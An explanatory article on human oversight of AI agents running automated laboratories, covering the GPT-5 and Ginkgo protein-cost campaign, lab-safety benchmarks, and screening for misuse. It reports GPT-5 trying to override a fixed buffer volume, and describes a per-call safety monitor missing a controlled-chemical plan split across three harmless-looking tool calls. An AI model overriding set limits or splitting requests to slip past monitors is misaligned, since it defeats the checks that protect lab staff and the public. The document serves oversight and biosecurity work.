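# Human oversight of automated scientific research and of the experimental protocols that AI generates

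## How an automated research pipeline works and where people take part

In automated scientific research, software chooses some or all of the experiments and machines carry them out. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists use it mainly for problems with too many combinations to try by hand, such as finding a better catalyst or a cheaper mixture for making a protein. Increasingly, the software is an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. These tools can include literature search, data analysis and the programs that run the instruments. The agent produces a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, as text for a person or code for a robot. Human oversight is how people set limits on this work, check it, stop it and decide whether to rely on its results.

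Automated research is older than language models. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, describe chemistry systems from the 1980s that measured a reaction, adjusted the conditions and tried again. In the 2000s, a robotic system called Adam studied yeast genes by forming hypotheses, running experiments to decide between them and updating their probabilities. King (2026), one of its builders, calls it the first machine to make new discoveries this way in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. Language models came into use in 2023 with systems such as Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to search documentation, write code and run chemistry equipment.

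*Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* describes equipment ranging from single instruments, through linked robotic workcells, to cloud laboratories and self-driving laboratories. A cloud laboratory runs experiments automatically for customers who submit them remotely. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. A cloud laboratory becomes part of a self-driving one when an AI agent submits the experiments.

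### The research cycle

Chemists usually describe the work as a cycle of four stages: design, make, test and analyse. Biologists describe much the same cycle as design, build, test and learn.

At the design stage, the agent reads earlier results, and sometimes the literature, and proposes what to try next. Software then translates the proposal into commands for particular instruments. At the make stage, robots dispense, mix and heat the materials. At the test stage, instruments measure the products. At the analyse stage, the agent converts raw signals into results, compares them with its predictions and starts a new design. Many self-driving laboratories pick experiments with a statistical optimisation method rather than a language model. Some designers give an agent only part of the cycle. The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), for example, interprets results and selects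 measurements but does not directly control the instrument.

The four-stage picture leaves out a lot of human work. Beal and Rogers (2020), in *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering*, add two activities that such diagrams tend to omit. Configuration connects the output of one stage to the input of the next, and curation puts protocols and inventories into machine-readable form. In 2020 they found large gaps in the automation of both.

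For oversight, the handovers between stages matter as much as the stages themselves. King calls every arrow in the loop a potential failure point. A hypothesis can read well but make no scientific sense. Software can mistranslate a sound design for an instrument. A robot can issue the right command and still fail physically, and a correct statistical analysis can answer the wrong question. These errors show up at different points, so a person checking only one point will miss most of the errors that appear elsewhere.

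### One campaign from start to finish

A project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company with its own cloud laboratory, shows how the work is divided in practice. The project was a campaign, a series of experiments with one objective and one set of limits. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to Ginkgo's robots and gave it the task of reducing the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. To make proteins without living cells, researchers break cells open, keep the machinery that was inside them (the lysate), and add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with salts, energy sources and other ingredients. The test protein was a green fluorescent protein, which biologists like because its glow is easy to measure.

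Each round began with GPT-5 filling in a design for a plate of 384 tiny wells, which held 78 different mixtures in four copies each, plus controls and reference samples. For the first round the model had no example reactions or earlier data. Every design then went through an automatic check, a software or hardware test that blocks, changes or defers an action without human judgement. This check tested whether the plate had the right layout, enough copies, the required controls, volumes within limits and ingredients that were in stock. Some designs failed, so the team generated twice as many as it needed. Ginkgo's software converted the accepted designs into instrument runs. The robots mixed the reactions, incubated them, generally for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 then analysed the data, wrote a notebook entry and designed the next round. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed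 experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, the model's part took about an hour per cycle.

The team also tried to rank the designs that had passed. In the first three rounds, a second language model, told to act as a principal investigator, critiqued them. The next two rounds used no scoring, and the last used a rubric written by human experts. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling in the rounds without scoring. This suggests that the AI reviewer was of little help in judging the quality of designs.

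Smith and colleagues describe human intervention as largely limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials, but their account of the project shows that people did more than this. Ginkgo staff wrote all the protocols that ran the robots, because the team had decided not to let GPT-5 write them. When early results varied by more than 40% between wells that should have matched, staff reformulated several stock solutions and reduced the typical variation to 17%. GPT-5 suggested new ingredients, and staff bought the ones they could find. After the third round, staff switched to a different DNA template and improved the lysate. The list of contributions names eight people who handled materials and manual experiments, and six who monitored the laboratory remotely.

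In six months the campaign covered 580 plates and more than 36,000 reaction compositions. The cost of the protein fell by about 40%, from the best published figure of $698 per gram to $422, and the yield rose by 27%. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the model. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained internet access, analysis tools, fuller data and the paper reporting the previous record. The improved DNA and lysate also came into use in that round. The $422 figure comes from follow-up tests that staff ran by hand in small tubes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that the result covers one protein and one system, and that protocol improvements and reagent handling still needed human oversight.

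Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in two of 480 plates after the plates had been run. In one, GPT-5 made a unit conversion error, and every well received two sugars and none of the building blocks the reaction needs. In the other, it tried to override a fixed buffer volume to make room for more ingredients, which made the total volume too large. This is probably the plate that an OpenAI researcher described to Scientific American, in which the model had set the amount of water to a negative number. In the magazine's account, technicians saw the problem and ran the plate anyway at a slightly larger volume. The team later added a rule to block that error.

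Two in 480 is a low rate, but it excludes designs the software rejected and includes only flaws obvious enough for someone to find.

### Five points at which a person can intervene

The campaign had five places where a person could have changed what happened, and most automated research has the same five.

| Point | What the person decides | In the Ginkgo campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | What to look for, by which methods and at what cost | The two companies chose the process, the test protein and the aim of lower cost |
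| Approving the plan | Whether a proposed experiment may run | Software checked each plate; the published account describes no human approval plate by plate |
| Supplying materials | Which substances the robots can reach | Ginkgo staff bought, prepared and loaded the reagents |
| Watching the run | Whether to pause, repair or stop | Ginkgo staff monitored the laboratory remotely |
| Accepting the result | Whether anyone should rely on it | Staff retested the best mixtures in other containers |

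The errors a person can catch depend on which part of the process they review. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, therefore argue that having a "human in the loop" is not a single safeguard that a system either has or lacks. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong number in a low-level command, while a person who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. The plate of sugars is an example of the first problem, because a reviewer reading a summary of the planned experiment would have had no reason to object.

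Supplying materials gets less attention than approval, but it limited GPT-5 more firmly in the Ginkgo campaign. The model could build mixtures only from a list that staff controlled. Most of the enzymes it proposed never reached the robots because they were not for sale. Restricting supply could also serve safety, though it would presumably be less effective in a facility that keeps a large stock or lets an agent place its own orders.

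People who monitor a run are mostly looking for physical faults. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) staged three: a robot that stopped halfway through moving a vial, a missing vial holder, and a dropped vial. Volunteers then fixed the faults from a workstation, using a 3D mouse and a camera feed to steer the robot arm. This setup lets a person deal with a spill or a jam without standing next to it, but the person can't tell from it whether the substance in the vial is the right one or a safe one.

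### Approving, supervising and reviewing

A person can have different degrees of control at each of these points. Approval means the system waits for the person to agree before it takes each action. Supervision means the system continues unless the person stops it. Review means the person looks at what happened once it is over.

Approving everything soon becomes impractical. Over six months, a person could carefully examine 580 plates, or about three a day, but not 36,000 mixtures, or about 200 a day. Some experiments also move too fast for any human approval. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) gives the example of imaging a crack as it spreads through a material at a thousandth of a millimetre per second. To follow the crack in fine detail, the system has to measure, decide and move within 10 milliseconds.

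In one common compromise, a researcher approves a campaign's objective, methods, materials and budget in advance, and the agent may act within those limits without asking again. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework, describes an arrangement of this kind, in which the system runs by itself within a restricted domain and calls a person when it nears the limits of that domain or encounters something new. *Safe-SDL* also cites Osprey, a system that requires a person to approve the plan before any hardware moves.

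Supervision works only if the person has time to react, authority to intervene and a safe state to return to. Zhu and Cai point out that if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control. Later review can correct a false conclusion before anyone builds on it, but it cannot undo a fire or a hazardous exposure. It therefore makes sense for people to approve irreversible steps beforehand and review the rest afterwards.

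### Scales of autonomy

Several researchers have proposed numbered scales for the division of labour between people and machines. Beal and Rogers, then at Raytheon BBN Technologies, adapted the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. At Level 0, people do essentially everything. At Level 3, the system runs several cycles unaided and calls people when it meets an anomaly or finishes a batch. At Level 5, people only set goals and receive results. Tobias and Wahab, of the research organisation MITRE, use Levels 1 to 5 of this scale and also present a version by Tom and colleagues that rates hardware and software separately.

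King has his own six-level scale and argues that autonomy is separate from reliability and risk. Le Houx wrote one for large shared facilities such as neutron and X-ray sources, where visiting scientists get a few days of machine time. At his Level 4, a person can veto significant changes of strategy, and he considers Level 5 an unacceptable operational risk there. *What is an autonomous lab?*, from the company Ginkgo Bioworks, bases its scale on how much planning and programming the customer hands over.

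The same level number can mean different things on different scales. A-Lab is a materials laboratory in Berkeley whose claims of new materials later needed correction. Tobias and Wahab put it at Level 4 and say that nobody has reached Level 5, while Le Houx cites it as a demonstration of Level 5. The GPT-5 campaign seems to be Level 4 by Ginkgo's published definitions, because an agent planned and submitted the experiments, and Level 3 by King's, because people had fixed the question and the range of permitted actions.

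A system's level also gives little information about which checks were in place. Zhu and Cai recommend replacing the single number with an account of who chose the goal, who turned it into actions, which limits operate outside the model, how the laboratory measures success, and who is responsible for the consequences. This account is more useful to anyone deciding whether a system may run.

### Sources of harm and kinds of protection

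Harm from an automated experiment can start in three ways. The first is a mistake in the protocol, such as a wrong unit, a missing step or a command that does not suit the instrument. The second is a dangerous product that nobody intended. An agent searching for a molecule with one useful property may find one that is also toxic, even if every step is correct. The third is deliberate misuse, where a person uses the agent or the laboratory to get a harmful product.

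The right person to check a plan depends on whether the risk is an unintended hazard or misuse. A scientist who approves a plan has good reason to catch mistakes and may well do so, but can miss an unintended hazard outside their training. Some decisions therefore need a domain expert, a person trained in the field of the experiment. The requester's approval does not protect against misuse, because the requester is the source of the danger. Guarding against it requires screening, in which somebody else examines a proposed experiment, or an order for materials, for dangerous products or misuse before it goes ahead.

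Laboratories also distinguish types of protection by their purpose. Operational safety protects against accidents while an experiment runs, such as fires, spills and collisions. Biosafety protects against accidental exposure to biological agents, or their accidental release. Biosecurity protects against the theft or deliberate misuse of biological agents, and against the misuse of biological knowledge. Scientific validity is separate from all three and concerns whether the result is true.

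A single check rarely covers more than one of execution, validity and safety. The software check in the Ginkgo campaign helped the robots run properly by keeping volumes within limits, and it helped with validity to some extent by requiring controls and repeated samples. None of the rules that Smith and colleagues describe concerns biosafety or biosecurity. Those depended on the choice of a familiar test protein and on the staff who controlled the ingredients. For the wider biosecurity implications, OpenAI refers to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing and reducing serious risks from its models.

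An experiment can pass one kind of check and fail another. The plate of sugars went through the robots without an accident but was scientifically worthless. An experiment can also correctly measure something that nobody should have made. Good containment protects staff from a pathogen but does not stop an authorised user from carrying a sample out of the building. Even within validity, Zhu and Cai note, a system can follow its protocol, take a sound measurement and draw a consistent conclusion, yet address the wrong question. A reviewer can use an instrument log to confirm that the protocol ran as written, but someone who knows the field has to judge whether the question was worth asking.

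## How generated protocols go wrong, and how often models miss the hazard

A protocol can read well, have the right format and pass the robot's software checks, and still be dangerous to run. The plate of sugars in the Ginkgo campaign was a harmless example, but the same kind of mistake with more reactive ingredients could hurt someone.

### Errors in the written protocol

The simplest error is a wrong condition, such as the wrong temperature, concentration or waiting time. Often the value would be right in a different setup. For example, a temperature copied from a small-scale method may be unsafe in a large flask, where the reaction can overheat because a large volume loses heat more slowly for its size.

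The order of steps matters too. Chemistry students learn to add acid to water because adding water to acid can make the mixture boil and spit. A reviewer who checks only ingredients and amounts will miss a reversed order. To catch it, they have to work out what is in the vessel at each step.

Missing precautions are harder to spot, because nothing on the page is wrong. Chemists write methods for other chemists and often leave out what any of them would do anyway, such as working in a fume hood or letting a vessel cool before opening it. A model that learned from these texts will probably leave out the same things. A robot does only what its instructions contain, so it would skip precautions that a trained person might take without thinking.

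Two materials that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. They may come into contact somewhere the protocol doesn't mention, such as a shared waste bottle or a tube that still holds traces of the previous experiment. Each protocol could then pass review by itself, because the hazard would come from running both on the same equipment.

A run can also fail for reasons other than errors in the text. *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark of robot failures in chemical self-driving laboratories, divides failures into five groups: perception, grasping, motion, logic and safety. Logic failures are steps in the wrong order or left out, and safety failures are breaches of laboratory safety rules. The other three groups cover physical failures, in which the robot cannot find an object, lets it slip or stops partway through a movement. A physical failure can have the same effect as a mistake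 in the text. For example, if a robot fails to put a lid on a container and carries on, the run misses that step even though the protocol included it.

### Errors about the state of the room

Someone who writes a protocol has to assume, for example, that the fume hood is running, the rack is in its place and the last container was clean. A person at the bench can check most of this at a glance, but a robot often can't. *PREVENT* (2025), which proposes a way for mobile laboratory robots to assess risk before they act, explains that laser range-finders and force sensors do not let a robot detect small hazards in its path, such as a vial, a contaminated glove or a spill. A robot may also fail to notice that it has dropped a vial, or that the vial it is about to lift is in the wrong position.

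Mobile robots add hazards of their own. Their lithium-ion batteries can explode if a fire reaches them. *Chemist Eye* (2025), from a chemistry group at the University of Liverpool, also lists collisions between robots and people, and spills or contamination caused by robots.

An AI agent is further removed from the laboratory, since it has only the information that sensors, instruments and people report. If the robot drops a vial and the software still records the step as complete, the agent will plan the next step as if the vial were still in place. Over a run of several hours, small differences between the record and what happened can add up. *Labference* (2026) tests whether a model chooses an appropriate next action given what actually happened in the laboratory.

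### Written tests of laboratory safety

Most of the evidence on how often models miss hazards comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions and scoring rules. One of the most detailed is LabSafety Bench, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in January 2026. It has 765 multiple-choice questions, some with images, and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. The scenarios form the basis of 3,128 open-ended tasks, in which a model must identify the hazards or predict the consequences of an unsafe action.

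The developers tested 19 models. The best one answered 86.55% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 70% on identifying the hazards in a scenario. Scenarios are harder because the model has to think of the hazards itself, whereas in a multiple-choice question it only has to recognise the right answer. Reviewing a new protocol is much more like identifying the hazards in a scenario.

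In the first version of the benchmark, from October 2024, GPT-4o outscored the human participants on the easier task. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o would be safer to work with than a person, because a written test leaves out much of what an experienced person notices at the bench.

The scores are now out of date, since most of the models are from 2024 and early 2025. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, notes that the journal received the manuscript in May 2025 and accepted it that November, so some of the models were already outdated when the results came out. It also cites a warning by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, that when a weak model comes close to passing a test, a better one will often pass it later. A newer model might well score above 70%, but the difference between recognising a hazard and thinking of it will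 probably outlast any particular score.

LabSafety Bench found that retrieval-augmented generation made most of the models it tested less accurate, including some of the strongest. Developers often use this method to try to improve accuracy. Software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the question. In this test, the documents were safety guidance from the World Health Organization and the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

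The passages could do damage even when they were correct. *Contextual Distraction* explains that general guidance can draw a model's attention away from the small details that make a scenario dangerous. A page about storing solvents, for instance, might distract a model from the one bottle without a cap. The commentary suggests that developers could keep retrieval but have the model answer first, then retrieve the guidance and explain any conflict between the two. That seems sensible, but the commentary reports no test of it. Until someone runs one, a laboratory has little reason to assume that an agent is safer because it can search the safety manual.

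### Hazards in pictures of a real laboratory

Written scenarios don't test whether a model notices things for itself. Sun, Chi and colleagues tested this in *LABSHIELD* (2026) with pictures from real laboratories. They placed a robot with cameras on its head, torso and wrists at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. Laboratory staff wrote example tasks, language models generated many more, and experts helped narrow them down to 164. The tasks range from picking up one object to long procedures that take the robot across the room.

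Each task has one of four risk levels, each calling for a different response. The robot may go ahead with a harmless task, but it should check its own work on a low-risk one. If there is a moderate hazard, such as broken glass or an unsealed bottle, it should stop and alert a person. The model should refuse tasks at the highest level, which could cause a severe reaction or major damage.

More than 30 models took a multiple-choice test and a second test in which they had to name the unsafe factors in the scene, explain what could go wrong, rate the risk and plan the robot's actions. The safety score is the average of ten measures from the second test. For the models in the main results, this score was on average 32.0 percentage points lower than the multiple-choice score.

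The two scores measure different things, so a drop between them does not prove much by itself. The drop is more convincing because people trained in the field took both tests, and their score fell by less than five points.

| | Multiple choice (%) | Safety score (%) | High-risk tasks rated too low (%) | Plan quality, according to an AI judge (%) | Plans that matched the experts' (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
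| Trained people | 92.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 32.9 | 86.6 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 22.9 | 73.7 | 42.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.9 | 48.6 | 34.3 | 84.0 | 49.4 |
| o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 79.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 28.6 | 78.4 | 32.9 |

The most worrying column covers high-risk tasks, those at the two upper risk levels, where the robot should stop or refuse. Gemini 3 Pro did best in the main results but still rated the danger too low in more than a fifth of these tasks. Anyone choosing a laboratory agent by multiple-choice score would have picked OpenAI's o3, which scored highest but underestimated the danger in almost half of them.

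The newer GPT-5.2 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4o on safety overall, mainly because it listed about 70% of the unsafe factors that experts had marked, against 33% for GPT-4o. But it did not rate severe risks any more accurately. It underestimated them slightly more often, though the percentages imply that there were only about 70 high-risk tasks, so the difference is about three tasks and may be chance.

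GPT-5.2 also raised many false alarms. Fewer than half of the unsafe factors it listed were on the experts' list. A person who has to read mostly false warnings may stop reading them carefully.

Sun and colleagues' figures are mixed on whether models that reason step by step before answering are less likely to underestimate hazards, although they conclude that such models are. The reasoning versions of the open Qwen models did underestimate hazards less, but OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, both underestimated them more than GPT-4o. Models built specially for controlling robots did no better than general ones.

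The last two columns concern the use of one model to check another. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, gave GPT-5.2's plans almost the same marks as the plans people wrote. But when the team compared both sets with the experts' own plans, half of GPT-5.2's matched, against 85% of the human ones. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge being too lenient. This is probably part of the reason, but they also acknowledge that a task can have several good plans, so some that didn't match may have been safe. Either way, a laboratory that relied on this judge would have had trouble telling the model's plans from a trained person's.

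Some of the failures began with how the models read the camera images. Sun and colleagues found that the models concentrated on solid, high-contrast objects and neglected transparent glassware, although a lot of what can break or spill in a chemistry laboratory is transparent. Sharper images helped, and the close-up view from the wrist cameras was more useful for small hazards than the view from further away. Safety performance also dropped substantially when the team removed the explicit safety rules from the prompts for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. A short set of rules thus seems to help, whereas long passages of guidance worsened performance in LabSafety Bench, but the two teams used different tests.

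The human baseline has limits too. Experts chose the reference answers from fixed lists of 14 kinds of unsafe factor and 12 kinds of hazard. People with similar training would tend to choose the same labels, so part of the gap between people and models may reflect differences in labelling rather than in knowledge of safety. But labelling is unlikely to explain all of a gap of more than 30 points.

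### Readings that are risky only in combination

A laboratory depends on sensors to detect invisible hazards such as vapours, which don't show up on camera. An agent that monitors a room has to interpret the sensor readings together, because two vapours can each be below their legal limit and still be harmful in combination.

Occupational hygienists, who study health risks at work, deal with this by adding up fractions. They divide each concentration C by its own limit L and take the sum:

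E = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

If E is greater than 1, the combined exposure is a concern, even if no single substance is over its limit. For example, two vapours that are each at 80% of their limit give an E of 1.6.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek, Kimi and Llama 3.1 8B would notice physical hazards. All five models were well behind the best systems by the time the results appeared. The test used 60 scenarios with invented readings for indoor air and other conditions such as heat, noise and vibration. In 20 scenarios, several readings were high but none exceeded its limit. In another 20, only one reading exceeded its limit, by 1% to 400%.

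The models almost always recognised when a single reading was over its limit, scoring 97.5% to 100%. They did much worse with combinations of readings. In one scenario, carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide, fine dust and organic vapours were each at 80% to 82% of their limits, and those fractions add up to about 3.2. The models typically checked each reading separately, found it within its safe range and concluded that the room was safe.

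Iqbal understates DeepSeek's performance in these scenarios by reporting that the models gave few or no warnings. The benchmark also scored how many of the expected actions, such as ventilating the room, each model recommended. DeepSeek recommended 76% of them when one sensor was over the limit and still recommended 59% when the readings were high in combination. Gemini fell from 77% to 17%, and GPT-4o from 28% to zero. Kimi and Llama did badly in both cases.

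Another score, for deciding whether a precaution was necessary, is less useful because the marking was so strict that no model reached 25% even when one sensor was clearly over its limit. Iqbal accepts that these figures are too low.

Some of the reference answers are also debatable. The sum is meant for substances that affect the body in similar ways, and carbon dioxide and fine dust probably do not. Iqbal recommends that a certified industrial hygienist check the answers.

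Even so, the failure is plausible, and a laboratory can easily avoid it. A few lines of ordinary code can compute the sum and sound an alarm the same way every time. Iqbal suggests such a rule, or an explicit instruction to assess the readings together, as possible fixes, but the benchmark tested neither.

### From test scores to accidents

These results measure how models perform on tests, not how often accidents would happen. GPT-5.2 underestimated the risk of a third of the high-risk tasks in LABSHIELD, but this does not mean that a third of its experiments would end badly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review, uses a framework from safety engineering in which risk depends on both the probability and the severity of harm. It found that some benchmarks treat the failure rate in a test as a real-world probability, and that some grade severity without a principled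 basis.

A model's miss rate on a benchmark is not enough to estimate how often a hazardous experiment would go ahead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one experiment in 100 contains a serious hazard, that the model misses a third of these hazards, and that other checks stop nine out of ten of the ones it misses. About one experiment in 3,000 would then go ahead with a serious hazard that nobody had caught. The benchmark provides only the miss rate. How common serious hazards are depends on what the laboratory works on, and how many the other checks stop depends on its equipment and staff. Those checks can also be much weaker than they look, because a person who approves the experiment based on a summary by the same model is likely to miss the same hazards.

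These test conditions could overstate or understate how often models would miss hazards in a real laboratory. More than two-fifths of the LABSHIELD tasks seem to be high-risk, a far larger share than in an ordinary day's work. But the team positioned the robot so that the objects in each task were clearly visible to at least one camera, which can't be guaranteed in a busy laboratory. The questions were also recognizably about safety, whereas an agent working to improve a yield may get no prompt to consider hazards. None of the three tests involved a long run, in which an agent makes hundreds of decisions and a mistake in one can carry over into the next.

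Records of real incidents would be better evidence, but they are sparse. *Safe-SDL* reports that robots in self-driving laboratories have collided with objects because the software had an incomplete model of the space or something blocked a sensor. It traces incidents in general to three gaps: unclear limits on where the system may operate, sensors that do not measure what matters, and too little checking of AI-generated procedures. These incidents fit the kinds of error that the benchmarks test for, but calculating a rate would also require a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

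A fair comparison would also include the accidents that automation prevents. Spills, fires and explosions have killed people in conventional laboratories. *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) describes how enclosed liquid handlers and interlocks (devices that stop a machine from operating in an unsafe state) keep hazardous substances away from staff. People still have to set up the machines and intervene often, so some exposure remains. An automated laboratory could plausibly have more protocol errors but fewer injuries, because nobody was at the bench when something went wrong.

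Near misses are a more promising source of data, since they have much the same causes as accidents and are likely to be more common. The overfilled plate in the Ginkgo campaign is a small example, and other laboratories can learn from it only because Smith and colleagues published it.

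## Screening proposed experiments for dangerous products and misuse

The benchmarks in the previous section mostly test whether a model notices how an experiment could go wrong. Screening is meant to catch experiments that nobody should run, even if they went as planned.

AI agents run molecular biology experiments at AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its developers' 2025 preprint describes several checks on whether a run will work, but none on whether the experiment would be dangerous.

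### What AutoDNA did and what people did

AutoDNA is meant for people without laboratory expertise, who type a request in everyday language. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its six agents. One plans the experiment, one searches the literature, one suggests improvements when results are poor, and one tracks the reagents in stock. A fifth turns the plan into code for the instruments. The sixth schedules and runs the code, then returns the results to the planner. The agents run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to VnExpress' *Tác nhân AI tự vận hành phòng thí nghiệm sinh học* (2026).

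In the longest demonstration, the researchers asked AutoDNA to store a sentence attributed to Stephen Hawking in DNA and read it back. The agents encoded the sentence in 78 short strands, had the machines synthesise and sequence them, and recovered the text. Nature published the results in early November 2026. The full cycle took 11,382 hardware operations over about 203.5 hours, or roughly one a minute, according to 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026). An operation is a single instruction to an instrument, such as setting a temperature. An earlier run, described in the preprint, took 9,365 operations.

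Wu and colleagues write that the earlier run needed manual intervention only to replenish reagents. In the later one, people also removed waste, replaced buffers and tubes, and added 108 pipette tips. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people had also built and configured the laboratory and prepared the reagents. They helped with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results.

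The researchers chose the demonstrations themselves, so in effect they had approved each experiment before it began. An outside user's request would not have that approval, and the preprint describes no step to replace it.

AutoDNA runs all code in a simulation before running it on the instruments. The simulation tracks the volume of each liquid and checks instrument settings and the positions of tubes and plates. In one experiment, the simulation caught code that would have measured a sample's fluorescence before the sample was in the instrument. The agent that writes the code also found that it had left out a transfer step. Without that step, the machines would have heated and measured empty wells.

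Either mistake would have wasted a run. But the simulation contains no information about what a piece of DNA could do outside the laboratory, so a well-written protocol for a dangerous experiment would pass. The agent that manages reagents rejects plans that need materials the laboratory doesn't have, but it doesn't check whether the remaining plans are safe.

### The argument about people in the loop

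When the Nature paper came out, the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks questioned whether AutoDNA had enough human oversight. Turner quotes his objection from Nature's news report: "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop." Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with steps at which a person must authorise the work and ways to monitor and pause a running experiment.

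James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, wrote in a Nature commentary accompanying the paper that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity", and that a key safeguard is to screen proposed experiments before anyone conducts them. Such screening becomes more important as more people gain access to these laboratories.

A person in the loop during the run, as Lucks wants, would have trouble recognising misuse, because small amounts of clear liquid moving between tubes look much the same whatever the DNA encodes. Zou's timing, before the run, is better for catching misuse because the whole plan is available and nothing has been made yet. Chen's authorisation steps, so far only proposed, could serve the same purpose if the person authorising the work can see what it would produce and knows enough to judge it.

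The evidence that AutoDNA itself is dangerous is limited. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, with no work on cells or animals, and Turner notes that the paper does not establish that a novice could use the system for dangerous work. The longer-term concern is that a laboratory that carries out experiments for non-experts supplies much of the hands-on skill they lack. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes this skill, which is hard to learn outside a professional laboratory, as historically one of the main safeguards against catastrophic misuse. As such laboratories weaken that safeguard, others have to prevent more of the misuse.

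### Who is asking, and for what purpose

A laboratory can start screening by confirming who the requester is, where they work and whether the request fits their field. For some biological work, it can also ask for approval from an institutional biosafety committee, the local body that reviews such research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, recommends a similar system for AI models, in which virologists and others with a legitimate need get access to sensitive capabilities after verification. It also argues that identity checks deter people who would rather stay anonymous.

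AI agents complicate this check because a request may come from a software account several steps removed from any person. The laboratory then needs a record linking each experiment to whoever authorised it. Turner recommends keeping such records and controlling who can use the system.

Cloud laboratories depend heavily on customer checks because they may never meet their customers. In an ordinary laboratory, colleagues and supervisors usually know roughly what a person is working on and might ask about an odd experiment, but a remote customer has no colleagues on site. A cloud laboratory does receive the full protocol, so it can compare the customer's description of the project with what the robots would do. A check when the account opens is not enough, since the customer's work can change completely afterwards. It makes more sense to also screen each new kind of experiment.

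The stated purpose matters because a hazardous substance can have a legitimate industrial or medical use, but it is weak evidence because the requester writes it. In *Controlling Risks of AI in Chemical Science with Agents*, He, Guan and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the judgements of SciGuard, their screening system for chemistry, depend partly on what users enter, which can be incomplete or deliberately misleading. A good explanation can clear up a puzzling request for an ordinary product, but it should not be enough to release a dangerous one.

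### What the experiment would produce

The most direct way to screen a product is to check it against a list of dangerous substances. *ChemCrow* (2023) describes an early chemistry agent with a tool that compares a molecule's registry number with international lists of chemical weapons and the precursors used to make them. Such a lookup is fast, gives the same answer every time, and is easy to explain to a customer whose request it has blocked.

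A list contains only what somebody has already identified as dangerous. This is a particular problem for automated research, which often aims to find molecules that nobody has made before. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) reported that software designed to look for medicines could also propose a great many toxic molecules. Some were known chemical weapons, but many were new and so would not have been on any list. The team worked entirely on a computer and made none of the molecules, and making a molecule is much harder than proposing one. Still, the study changed how many people thought about screening, because the software was ordinary and its normal use was beneficial.

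Biological screening has a similar weakness. It usually looks for similarity between a DNA sequence and the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, so it can catch close relatives as well as exact matches. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out that a threat with almost no similarity to a known pathogen needs a different method. It proposes a mandatory evaluation before each experiment, in which software would also predict the product's structure and function.

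Predictions can cover new substances, but they are less certain than a match on a list. Someone has to decide how high a predicted risk must be before the software blocks the experiment. Lowering that threshold stops more dangerous experiments but also more harmless ones. A prediction is therefore probably a better reason to send an experiment to an expert than to refuse it outright.

The product can also change after the first check. An agent improving a molecule decides what to make as it goes along, so the tenth candidate may have little in common with the first. Even if a person has approved the whole campaign in advance, the screening software needs to examine each new product before the robots make it.

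### Steps that look harmless separately

Most dangerous projects consist largely of steps that researchers take every day, such as searching the literature, planning a synthesis and simulating a reaction. Screening each step separately is therefore unlikely to lead to an objection.

*SciTrace* (2026) describes a chemistry case in which an agent called three tools in a row and a safety monitor passed each call as normal research. A second check reviewed the three calls together and found that they formed a plan for making a chemical under strict international control. It blocked the plan and directed the agent towards substances that are not controlled. The second check worked because the first call gave the subject, the second gave the target and the third gave the conditions, so the danger was apparent only when the three were reviewed together. The developers chose this single example to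 illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often joint review works.

Reviewing requests jointly requires a record of earlier ones. SciGuard can check a user's previous questions for harmful patterns. In a laboratory, the record would also have to include completed experiments and orders for materials, which may be stored in separate computer systems. Keeping such a record also reduces privacy and confidentiality. A company that uses a cloud laboratory may not want anybody to piece together its research programme, even for a safety check.

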